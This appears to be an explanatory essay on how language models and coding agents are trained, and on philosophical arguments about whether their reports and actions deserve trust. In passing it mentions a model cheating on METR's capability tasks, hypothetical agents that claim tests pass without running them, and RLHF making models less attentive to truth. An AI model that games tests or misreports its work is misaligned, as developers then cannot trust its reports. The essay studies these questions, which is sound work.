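# Does next-token training give a reason to distrust what language model agents say and do?

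## How a language model is trained and how an agent acts

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece across an enormous body of writing. They then train it on example answers, people's judgements, and tasks whose results a computer can check. An agent is such a model running in a loop with another program, which carries out some of the model's output as actions (opening a file, searching the web, sending a message) and feeds the results back to the model. Many people infer from the first stage of training that whatever the system produces is merely plausible. Assessing that inference takes a basic knowledge of both the training and the loop.

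### Next-token training

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take three or four. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, software converts text into these numbers for the model and converts the numbers it outputs back into text (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

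For any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to one. The network's weights, a very large set of numbers, determine these probabilities, and training adjusts the weights.

Suppose the training text contains the words "The train leaves at noon", and count each word as one token. After "The train", the model gives "leaves" a probability of 0.2. After "The train leaves" it gives "at" 0.5, and after "The train leaves at" it gives "noon" 0.1. The loss at each position is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the three losses are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is about 1.5. A token that the model had given probability 1 would add nothing to the loss, and the loss grows without limit as q approaches zero. If a change to the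 weights raises the probability of "noon" from 0.1 to 0.2, the average falls to 1.3. For a text of N predicted tokens the general formula is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The three probabilities multiply to 0.01, the probability the model assigns to the whole continuation "leaves at noon". Lowering the average loss is therefore the same as raising the probability of the training text.

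A training program calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this with the next batch of text. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) shows the whole step in a few lines of code. The program gives the model a text, uses the same text shifted by one token as the answers, and scores every position at once. The model predicts each token from the real preceding text, even if it predicted the previous token badly.

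The loss uses very little information. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) represents the correct answer at each position as a list with a 1 for the token that came next and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Nobody has to mark a sentence as true, useful or well written (though predicting some sentences well may take knowing the facts behind them), so the method scales to very large amounts of training text. *Large Language Models* (2025) puts the usual amount at between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> tokens. In that much text, the same or nearly the same context appears many times with different continuations. If "noon" follows in a tenth of such cases, the loss is lowest when the model gives "noon" a probability of 0.1.

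Developers call this stage pretraining, and a model that has had no other training is a base model. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 were base models. The models people use today have had further training.

### From a distribution to a text

The network outputs a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, a program picks one token, appends it to the input, runs the model again, and repeats. The preceding text was always real during training, but during generation it includes tokens the program has picked, so an early pick affects everything after it.

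The program can pick the next token in several ways. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, greedy selection always takes the most probable. Plain sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it takes the least probable token one time in ten. Most products let the developer set a "temperature" that widens or narrows the gaps between the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, giving roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

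The distribution a model has learned is different from any particular text drawn from it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes confusing the two as a common mistake: people see one bland or wrong answer and attribute it to the model, when different sampling settings or a different prompt would have produced something else. The difference can be measured in agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do unaided, uses six independent runs of each task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, a model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. On the rest, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed with the same weights and instructions, so a single run of one of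 those tasks would have given a poor idea of what the agent could do.

### Post-training

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes post-training as a way to modify a next-token predictor for useful tasks. Post-training takes three main forms, and most current models have gone through all three.

The simplest method is training on example answers. People or other models write good responses to a range of requests, and the developers train the model to predict those responses token by token. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) stresses that the loss is the same as in pretraining. The only difference is the text, which is much smaller in quantity and much higher in quality.

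Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's preferences among its answers, rather than on a text to copy. The model produces several answers to a request, and human raters say which they prefer. The developers fit a second network, a reward model, to these judgements so that it can score any answer. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This rewards whatever the raters liked, to the extent that the reward model has captured their preferences.

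In reinforcement learning on checkable results, a program takes the place of the raters. It compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the code that the model has written. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) sets the procedure out: the model receives a problem x and generates an output y, which may include a long stretch of reasoning before the answer; a verifier assigns a reward r(x, y); and training adjusts the weights θ to make the expected reward as large as possible,

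$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts to repair a piece of software and three pass the tests. Training then makes outputs like those three more probable and outputs like the other five less probable. The training data doesn't need to contain the correct repair. But the signal is crude. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it shows that an attempt failed but not where it went wrong. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls this kind of training the method of choice for developing reasoning in language models. It adds that developers now also use the method where no exact check exists, with a grader that scores answers against a written list of criteria.

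After all this training, the model still returns a probability for each possible next token, but the probabilities are no longer estimates of how a text from the training collection would continue. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of a dirty joke. The most likely last word may be a swear word, but ChatGPT will often choose a different punchline because its developers trained it not to swear.

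Each form of post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate part to remove. Lin also counts it as a common misconception that post-training is a filter on top of an unchanged base model. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) cites a finding that reinforcement learning alters only a fraction of the model's weights.

Some products also use filters that are separate from the model. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's most capable generally available model, describes safeguards that flag many queries about biology and cybersecurity and send them to a less capable model. Anthropic can vary such safeguards from one product to another. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, those two products share one underlying model, but Mythos 5, which is available only to selected partners, lacks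 some of the restrictions. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is restricted both by filters and by its own weights. In Lin's account, the official app runs filters on the company's servers that interrupt answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but the downloadable weights also produce refusals without any filter. Outside groups have reduced those refusals, but they had to retrain the model or edit its weights.

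### The agent loop

A model by itself only emits tokens. To make an agent, developers add a second program, the harness, which connects the model to tools. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the harness puts together an input that contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, facts about the computer it is running on, and the user's request. If some of the tokens the model emits in response form a tool call, meaning a request in an agreed format to run a command or open a file, the harness executes the call, appends the result to the input, and runs the model again on the longer text. When the output contains no tool call, the loop ends and the user gets the final message.

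The harness mostly just carries out the model's tool calls. GitHub's documentation for its coding agent calls this program "purely mechanical", since it runs whatever tools the model's output specifies and then calls the model again. Tool calls and their results are part of the same token sequence as everything else. OpenAI publishes a library for one format that works this way. The library converts a conversation, including tool results, into tokens for the model and parses its output tokens into separate messages.

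The model's weights stay fixed while the agent works. At each step, the model can use only what training left in its weights and what is in the current input. A long session can include hundreds of tool calls, and the input may exceed the model's limit. Codex then replaces the input with a shorter version that covers the session so far.

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but mistakenly charges for delivery on orders of exactly $50. A developer asks an agent to fix the bug. The project has twelve automated tests, which are short programs that run the shop's code on known cases and check whether the results are correct. The test for an order of exactly $50 is failing.

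| Step | What the model emits | What the harness does | What enters the next input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to read the file `delivery.py` | Opens the file | The text of the file, with the line `if total > 50` |
| 2 | A remark that the comparison leaves out orders of exactly 50, and a call to replace `>` with `>=` | Changes the file on disk | A confirmation of the edit |
| 3 | A call to run the tests | Runs them | The line "12 passed" |
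| 4 | A message that the bug is fixed and all tests pass | Finds no tool call and shows the message to the developer | Nothing, because the loop has ended |

Real sessions look much like this. In one that Anthropic documents, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file. The agent's first call runs the tests, three of which fail, and its next call opens the file.

The calls to read the file, edit it and run the tests are actions. Each has an effect outside the model once the harness executes it, and the edit stays on disk whatever the model outputs afterwards. The remark about the comparison and the closing message are statements, which are true or false. The edit works if the shop now charges the right amount. Bolin notes that a software agent's main output is often the code on the user's machine, and that the closing message signals that the work is over.

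The line "12 passed" belongs in neither group. The testing program produced it, and the model received it as input. The model then wrote the closing message. The probabilities for that message depend on text that includes the test result, but the harness does not compare the message with the result.

The model produces statements and actions in the same way. Both the `>=` in the edit and the word "pass" in the closing message came from probability distributions over the vocabulary. If the model gave `>=` a probability of 0.97 and `==` a probability of 0.02, the program would pick `==` in about two runs out of a hundred. The harness would write it into the file as it did `>=`, and the shop would start charging for delivery on an order of 80 dollars. A test for such an order would then fail, and the failure would appear in the model's next input.

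Some output is harder to classify as a statement or an action. A code edit is an action, but it may include a comment explaining the code, which is a statement. Many models also produce reasoning before they act. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide for developers who use its openly available models, assigns reasoning, tool calls and final answers to separately labelled channels and advises against showing users the raw reasoning. Later tokens still depend on that reasoning, whether or not users see it.

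### What agents can do in late 2026

Current agents can do much harder tasks than fixing a one-character bug. METR measures their limit by a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, at which an agent succeeds half the time. It regards figures above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. In June, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 71 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, after discarding the attempts in which the model had cheated. The confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not consider the estimate robust.

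Models score further below the maximum on tests of finished work. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes FrontierCode as the first benchmark to test whether a project's maintainer would accept a code change. On its second version, Anthropic reports 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 32.4% for the previous model. On the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects, the score rose from 17.9% to 41.3%.

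OpenAI has published figures from its own research staff. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without human help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Work that looked complete often needed substantial correction, but the researchers still use agents heavily. OpenAI (2026) calculated that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day worked by a human.

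## The argument that such outputs are only plausible

People who know how developers train language models often conclude that nobody should take the models' outputs at face value, however high the benchmark scores. Their usual reason is that the system only predicts the next word. Stated in full and in its strongest form, the training argument has six premises, and premises 4 and 6 are also conclusions from earlier ones.

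1. An agent's output comes from a process that developers trained to predict the next token.
2. What developers trained a system for tells us what it does.
3. Training for likely text is not training for truth or success.
4. So the agent's outputs are merely plausible.
5. This holds for its actions as well as its statements.
6. So people should not trust its outputs without an independent check.

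Premise 3 is correct about the loss, even if predicting some text well requires knowing the facts. If a web page lists a train's departure time as noon but the train leaves at 12:15, training on that page raises the probability of "noon".

Premise 1 leaves out post-training. A defender of the argument can reply that the approval of human raters, which some post-training rewards, isn't the same as truth either. Reinforcement learning on checkable results is harder to answer, because the reward depends on, for example, whether code passes its tests. The strongest version of the argument is therefore that next-token training built most of the system's abilities and later stages only adjust them.

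The step to premise 6 also needs the rarely stated principle that a source deserves trust by default only if its outputs depend on the facts. The argument doesn't imply that the outputs are usually wrong. Someone could accept every figure on what agents can do in late 2026 and still hold that a developer shouldn't rely on a particular closing message. An independent check is one whose result doesn't come from the same model. Tests that the shop's programmers wrote before the agent started would count, but tests that the agent wrote for its own edit would count for much less.

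### What "plausible" means

An output is plausible if it resembles what a competent source would say or do, whether or not it is true or works. For the delivery bug, the competent source is an experienced programmer, who would write `>=`.

Four other properties are easy to confuse with plausibility. An output is probable as text if the model gives it a high probability as a continuation. A statement is probably true if the evidence a person has makes it more likely than not, so the same statement can be probably true for one person and probably false for another. A statement is true if things are as it describes them. An action is successful if it achieves what the user wanted, which here means the shop charges the right amount.

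These properties usually go together, but for any two of them, an output can have one and lack the other. In each variation below, the agent changes `>` to `>=` and ends by reporting that all twelve tests pass. The last column is about the edit, and the others are about the report.

| What happens | Plausible | Probable as text | Probably true | True | Edit successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tests pass, but the checkout page has its own copy of the delivery rule and still charges | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
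| The testing program shows an old result, and one test, itself out of date, now fails | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The agent skips the tests. The developer saw an unrelated test fail this morning and doesn't know that a colleague has since repaired it | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The tests pass, and the agent reports this in an unusual sentence | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The last row is less odd than it looks, because even a good sentence can have a very low probability. If each of its twelve tokens has a probability of 0.3, their joint probability is about one in two million, yet the sentence may be exactly what a good programmer would write. Text can also be quite probable when a competent source would offer something better. For example, a base model that receives the bug as a question on a web forum might continue with another user asking whether anyone ever solved it.

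An output can also be right without being plausible. If the agent had written `if not total < 50`, the shop would have charged correctly, though few experienced programmers would write the condition that way.

### What "merely" adds

In the original session, the agent's report was both plausible and true. Plausibility is therefore no reason for distrust, and the argument depends on the word "merely" in premise 4.

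"Only plausible" can mean that training aimed only at plausibility. Premise 3 supports that, at least for pretraining. It can also mean that the output is plausible but doesn't depend on the facts, so the agent would probably have produced the same report if a test had failed. Premise 6 depends on this stronger meaning. An output is truth-tracking if it would probably have been different had the facts been different, and on the strong reading of premise 4, the agent's outputs are not truth-tracking. A developer could test this by breaking the code on purpose, running the agent again and checking whether the report changes.

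Premise 2 is supposed to take the argument from the weaker meaning to the stronger one. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) identify a fallacy in a closely related argument, that language models can't be good models of some mental capacity because they "merely" perform statistical calculations or next-token predictions. They argue that facts about a model's architecture, learning objective, size and training data are often not enough to settle such questions, and that researchers also need experiments on the trained model's behaviour and inner workings. They discuss cognition rather than trust, but the two arguments use "merely" in the same way.

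### Removing a reason to believe

Suppose the agent reports that the bug is fixed, but when the developer places an order for exactly $50, the shop charges for delivery. The developer then has evidence that the report is false. Philosophers call such evidence a rebutting defeater.

Suppose instead that the developer learns that this agent ends every session with the same report, whatever happened. This is an undercutting defeater. It removes the report's support for the claim that the bug is gone, but doesn't show that the bug is still there. The distinction goes back to the epistemologist John Pollock. The training argument offers an undercutting defeater, so a single answer from an agent, right or wrong, does not settle whether the argument is correct.

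How much support a report gives can be put in numbers. Let F stand for "the bug is fixed" and M for "the agent reports that it is fixed". Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(F\mid M)}{P(\text{not }F\mid M)}=\frac{P(M\mid F)}{P(M\mid \text{not }F)}\times\frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not }F)}$$

Suppose agents fix 60% of bugs like this one. If they give this report after 95% of successful repairs and 20% of failed ones, reading it raises the probability that the bug is fixed from 60% to 88%. If they give it after 60% of failed repairs, the probability rises only to 70%. If they give it after 95% of both, the report provides no evidence, but the probability stays at the general success rate of 60% rather than falling to zero.

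To undercut the report completely, the training argument has to show that the agent would send it about as often after a failure as after a success. The training objective doesn't specify those rates, so someone has to derive them from it using premise 2, or measure them.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, come close to claiming that the way a language model produces its answers removes any reason to believe them. They argue that nothing inside the model separates true continuations from false ones, since both are drawn from the same distribution. They coin the word "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausibility replaces the evaluation of evidence, and they hold that it persists even when the answers are accurate. They extend this to systems with tools, saying that connecting a model to documents or databases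 makes it "more convincing rather than more knowing".

But two outputs can come from the same distribution and still differ greatly in probability. In the delivery fix, `>=` was far more probable than `==`, and it was also correct. Whether to trust the outputs depends on whether the probabilities follow the facts across many such cases. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think this happens only by coincidence or when some outside mechanism constrains the output. That claim is in dispute, and showing that all the outputs come from the same distribution doesn't settle it. This objection doesn't answer their separate complaint about missing evaluation, because a user can receive an accurate answer and still have no grounds for believing it.

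### Stochastic parrots and sequence prediction

The best-known source for the training argument is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). It defines a stochastic parrot as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues from what the training data lacked. A language pairs forms with meanings, but the data contained only the forms, and training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The paper concludes that the resulting text can't be based on an intention to communicate, or on any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. Readers find the text coherent, it argues, because people interpret all language by imagining an author with something to convey. One of its examples is a biography of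 a Russian mercenary leader, full of dates, ranks and postings, that GPT-3 produced from a short prompt.

Much of the paper is about other harms, such as prejudice in the training data. It comes closest to making the whole training argument in an aside about people who ask a model for advice on tax avoidance, when it calls the output "synthetic and therefore not credible". The lack of an intention to communicate isn't enough to justify that "therefore". A thermometer has no such intention and no model of its reader, but people rely on it because its reading changes with the temperature.

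Bender and colleagues also give a reason for caution, which is that synthetic text can enter a conversation without any person or organisation being accountable for its truth. That would justify checking even a fairly accurate system, at least until a company accepts responsibility for what its system produces. Their paper discusses models such as BERT and GPT-3 only as producers and classifiers of text, so premise 5, which concerns actions, is a later addition.

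Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London had a more limited aim in an article on how people talk about language models. He advised users and developers to remember what the models are trained to do. If someone asks a bare model who first walked on the Moon, or where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, it is really answering the question of which words are likely to come next. The prediction task doesn't distinguish "Neil Armstrong", a fact about the world, from "the Shire", a fact about a novel. Users who forget this may credit the system with abilities it lacks.

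In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects some readers' interpretation of his earlier article, that a chatbot can't have beliefs because it is just a next-token predictor. He was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks the answer depends on the whole system. A chatbot that only exchanges text can't check whether a particular pot is full of water. Shanahan thinks our talk of belief originally applies to situations where someone can find out something like this and adjust what they say and do.

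Shanahan writes that less caution is needed as developers add images, then actions such as retrieving web pages or running code, and finally a real or simulated robot body. The agent in the shop example is some way up this scale, since running the tests is a little like looking into the pot. He therefore accepts premise 1 as a description of the core model but does not infer premise 4 from it. His conclusions are also about the use of words, and a system could be reliable at a task even if "belief" were the wrong word for its internal states.

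### The bullshit thesis and Fisher's reply

Other philosophers have stated the argument in terms of Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a liar pays attention to the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter pays no attention to it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it the wonderful place it is. The remark may well be true, but the politician neither knows nor cares whether it is.

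Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied the idea to ChatGPT in 2024. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and soft bullshit if not.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues confidently that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths, and if it does have intentions, its design suggests that it intends to produce convincing text rather than accurate text. The paper argues more tentatively that ChatGPT also produces hard bullshit. ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, and if that function amounts to an intention, ChatGPT intends to pass for something with an agenda of its own. The paper acknowledges that this step relies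 on controversial views about minds.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater grant that true sentences are often likely, so a model can answer correctly more often than chance. But they still count its correct answers as bullshit. Their thesis therefore can't be used to estimate how often the answers will be wrong, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to rely on an agent's report.

Later work attributes the problem to parts of training other than the prediction task. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that a system whose reward function is indifferent to truth is bullshitting, whatever its intentions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces a "Bullshit Index" to measure this indifference and finds that it increases with reinforcement learning from human feedback. True but misleading statements also become more frequent and more harmful. This is evidence for distrust, but it doesn't fit premise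 1 well, because the increase occurs during a stage of training after next-token prediction. It also suggests that indifference to truth is a matter of degree and that developers might be able to reduce it.

Fisher, a philosopher at Cardiff University, replies that language models can bullshit but need not. She sees a difficulty in the Glasgow argument. If a model has no mind, it isn't clear that it says anything, any more than the wind says "shhh" in the trees, and something that says nothing can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Fisher therefore considers procedure instead of the speaker's attitude. She defines mindless bullshitting as issuing propositional content in response to a fact-seeking prompt without having assessed whether that content is true or false. Unconstrained next-token generation fits this definition, but a system that checks whether its answers are true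 before giving them does not.

In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond, though she knew of no such event. ChatGPT produced a story set in the summer of 1992, with photographers on hand and Major smiling as he climbed out. Given the same prompt in November, it said there was no record of such an incident. Fisher takes the change to illustrate what a guardrail could do, though she doesn't present it as a lasting fix, since other users still got false stories from similar prompts. A program could compare a draft with online sources before the user sees it. The system could also pass factual questions to a search engine, or to a calculating program such as Wolfram|Alpha, instead of generating the answer freely.

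Her standard is deliberately low. It requires some attempt at verification, but the output can be false and the sources can be bad. Likewise, a person who repeats a false belief from a bad newspaper is not bullshitting. Her reply therefore answers the charge of bullshit but does not refute premise 6, because checked outputs may still be wrong often enough to need another check.

The delivery bug is a borderline case for Fisher's definition, which depends on whether information that would confirm or refute an output constrains it. No program checked the closing message, but the model's input included the line "12 passed". If "1 failed" would have led to a different message, the test result did constrain it. An agent that skipped the tests and wrote the same message would have been bullshitting, even if every test would have passed.

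### Plausible code and correct code

Programmers make a similar argument, that language models write plausible code rather than correct code. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by an engineer at a software security company, compares the models with compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. A compiler must preserve a program's meaning, and any change of meaning counts as a defect in the compiler, but a language model comes with no such guarantee.

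The engineer asked three leading models of the time to translate a short C function that adds one to a whole number into Python. All three gave the obvious translation. But whole numbers in C have a maximum size, and the language doesn't define what happens beyond it, whereas in Python the number keeps getting larger. None of the models mentioned this difference. The engineer concedes that an exact translation was impossible without knowing what the original programmer expected to happen at the limit, so a human translator would have had to ask.

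The article's main example is a real attempt to fix a bug. Vendetect, a Trail of Bits program that looks for copied code, crashed while a developer was using it. The developer asked Claude for help, and Claude attributed the crash to a complicated function that calls itself. The developer then submitted a detailed bug report and a rewritten function. The reviewer, who had written the original function, at first found the explanation plausible. The new version stopped the crash, but the program no longer produced any output and failed its tests. The original function had been working correctly. The program had crashed because two of the developer's files had names that differed only in a capital letter, which the file system on a Mac treats as the same name.

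The diagnosis and the repair were both plausible, but the diagnosis was false and the repair failed. The repair looked successful because the crash no longer occurred. This is a single anecdote about a 2025 model, so it can't show how common such errors are. It does show that a plausible output can mislead an expert for a while in a case where running the existing tests exposes the fault.

This example supports the training argument less than it might seem to. Trail of Bits attributes the error to missing context, because the code didn't make it obvious that the function could call itself only a few times. The article compares Claude to a junior developer on the first day with an unfamiliar project. Such a developer might make the same mistake without any next-token training. The article's advice is to review and test every change, and the engineer still considers the productivity gains real.

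The programmer Simon Willison distinguishes generated code that fails when it runs from generated code that runs but does the wrong thing. A call to a function that doesn't exist, for example, produces an error message that an agent can often use to correct the code. He considers this a form of fact-checking that prose lacks. The second kind of error is more dangerous, and the edit that misses the checkout page's own copy of the delivery rule is an example. The program runs and all twelve tests pass, but customers with a $50 order still pay for delivery.

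## Whether a training objective settles what the trained system does

Premise 2 of the training argument is that what developers trained a system for tells us what it does. "Tells us" can mean that the objective settles the matter, so nobody has to examine the system itself. It can also mean that the objective is evidence, making some behaviour more likely, but that other evidence can outweigh it. The argument works only with the first meaning, because its conclusion covers every output of every agent.

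### Debunking arguments from origins

In philosophy, a debunking argument undermines a belief or capacity by pointing to how it came about. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) classifies the debunking arguments about whether language models have beliefs, understanding or experiences.

They sort the arguments in two ways. A debunker can appeal to how developers trained a model or to how the model now produces its outputs. The debunker can then claim either that this fact already explains the behaviour, so there is no need to posit a mind, or that it rules out a mind as the explanation. The middle column below gives their example for each combination. The last column applies the same form of argument to trust in an agent's report that it has fixed the delivery bug.

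| Form | Against minds | Against trust |
|---|---|---|
| Training, superfluity | Training on human descriptions of experience fully explains a model's reports of being conscious | Training on text in which programmers announce repairs fully explains the report, whether or not the bug is gone |
| Training, exclusion | Understanding requires a history of working out what other speakers intend, which models lack | Only training for truth can make outputs depend on the facts, and the model was trained for likely text |
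| Mechanism, superfluity | Next-token prediction fully explains an apparent assertion, so there is no need to add a belief | A series of draws from probability distributions fully explains the report, so there is no need to add that it depends on the test result |
| Mechanism, exclusion | Pain requires a body, and multiplying matrices is a disembodied process | True and false continuations come from the same distribution, so nothing in the process can separate them |

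The second example in the middle column comes from Bender and colleagues' claim about stochastic parrots. The last entry on trust is the view of Quattrociocchi and colleagues.

### When two explanations compete

A superfluity argument works only if accepting the debunking explanation requires rejecting the other one. The debunking explanation must also be the better of the two, for instance because it assumes fewer things.

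In the original delivery session, one explanation of the closing message is that the model's input contained the line "12 passed". Another is in terms of token probabilities. The two are compatible because those probabilities depended on that line, and they describe the same event in different detail. Similarly, we can describe a calculator as adding or as switching transistors on and off. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues make the same point about people, whose behaviour has both a neurological and a psychological explanation. They argue that debunkers must either debunk human minds by the same reasoning or explain why the two kinds of explanation are compatible only in humans.

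Explaining a model's behavior by its training often doesn't rule out other explanations. Next-token prediction on a broad range of text includes many different tasks. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is doing arithmetic, and predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is drawing a logical conclusion. Likewise, predicting what a careful programmer writes after a list of test results is reporting those results. A model may fail to learn these tasks, but the objective doesn't prevent it from learning them.

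Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that some explanations from training compete with explanations that take the model's statements to be true. A model that has learned from human descriptions of experience would produce such descriptions whether or not it had any experiences. The same criterion, whether training explains a statement equally well if it is false, applies to trust. If a coding agent skips the tests and still says they pass, its training on how programmers usually end such sessions fully explains the message.

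A model's account of its own workings can be wrong even when its answer is right. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. Inside the network, one path estimated that the sum was near 92, while another worked out that it had to end in 5. But when asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add by a different process. If so, next-token training gives a reason to distrust the model's explanation but not its sum.

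### A description that fits every outcome

The debunking explanation has to be the better one, and it is usually judged better because it is simpler. But simplicity decides between two explanations only when they are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues object that the explanation from training is uninformative. One of their examples is the Sally-Anne task, in which Anne moves an object while Sally is away and the model has to predict where Sally will look for it. If the model succeeds, one can say that it was only predicting the next token, but one could have said the same if it had failed. The hypothesis that the model can work out what other people believe could more easily be proved wrong, since it implies that the model will also succeed at other tasks of this kind.

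A debunker might answer that the explanation from training does make a prediction, that the model will fail if the details of the story change. But that prediction arguably comes from a further hypothesis, that the model solves the task by shallow pattern matching. Next-token training is compatible with both shallow pattern matching and a general ability, so neither follows from the training alone.

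A correct fix for the delivery bug has the same two possible explanations. The model may have learned only that complaints about an exact amount go with replacing `>` with `>=`, or it may be able to work out from the rule and the failing test which orders should qualify. To find out, a developer could give the agent code for a shop that adds a surcharge to parcels heavier than 20 kilos but wrongly charges it at exactly 20. The right fix there is to change `>=` to `>`. The two explanations predict different results on this test, but knowing the training objective doesn't help us predict what the agent will do.

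This argument is strong against the claim that the training objective settles what a system does, but weaker against the claim that the objective is evidence of what it does. Some smokers live long lives and others die early, yet insurers are right to charge smokers more. Similarly, if next-token training tends to produce shallow solutions, then knowing that a model was trained this way is a reason to expect them, though not a guarantee.

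Both kinds of process can also contribute to a single answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it continued with "Austin". They found an intermediate step that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with a representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". But a shortcut that bypassed the intermediate step was also active.

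### Where trust differs from mentality

Exclusion arguments are easier to assess when they are about trust than when they are about minds. Nobody knows for certain whether experience requires a body, or whether a model that learns from human ratings comes to represent what people want. But a system's outputs depend on the facts if the facts influence them, and that can happen without training for truth. No one designed trees to record the weather, but many grow narrower rings in dry years, so climate scientists can use the rings to estimate past rainfall.

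Evidence that a model uses a shallow method also bears differently on understanding and reliability. Someone who showed that a model repairs boundary errors by shallow pattern matching would have a good case against crediting it with understanding. But reliability is the share of outputs that are right within a stated class of tasks, and a shallow method can be highly reliable within a narrow class. Its shallowness matters when a developer wants to rely on it for tasks unlike any it has been tried on.

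Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues presume that something which behaves as if it had a mind has one, unless there is a reason to think otherwise. They also treat people's readiness to speak of models as having beliefs as some evidence about what "belief" means. This approach favours the models too much when the question is whether to trust them. An agent should not be presumed trustworthy, because the fact that many people rely on it is poor evidence that its edits work, and a wrong edit costs the shop money. Refuting the training argument removes one reason for distrust, but the developer still needs a reason to trust the agent.

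### The argument from change of function

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, give another argument against premise 2. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give advice on baking. Both predict the next token. That doesn't explain why the baseball model can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is bad at telling someone how to whisk an egg.

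They also point out that multiplying arrays of numbers is a more basic description of what a language model does than predicting tokens. Yet hardly anyone concludes that the model is just a number cruncher. They think this is because developers adjusted the numbers so that the model would predict tokens. But developers later adjusted the same numbers so that it would answer questions and give advice. By the same reasoning, this later adjustment makes the model more than a next-token predictor.

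This relies on an account in which a thing's function is what its makers designed it to do. A new use changes that function only if the makers also rework the thing for that use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started to play with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy, added colours and made moulds for it, and it became a toy. WD-40's makers developed it to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, and it works well as one, but the company seems to have left the basic product largely as it was, so on this account it is still a water displacer.

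If reworking something for a new use is enough to give it a new function, then post-training gives a next-token predictor a new function. Even if reinforcement learning alters only a fraction of the weights, the size of the change doesn't seem to matter. Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner before it became a toy, and adding colour to it was also a modest change.

The new function is less clear. If developers reward the approval of human raters, the function may be to please raters. If they reward code that passes its tests, it may be to pass tests, which the agent can do even if the checkout page still charges for delivery. A defender of the training argument could therefore accept that the function has changed and argue instead that the agent was trained only to please people and pass tests. This version has the same weakness as the old one, because it still infers what the system does from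 what its developers rewarded.

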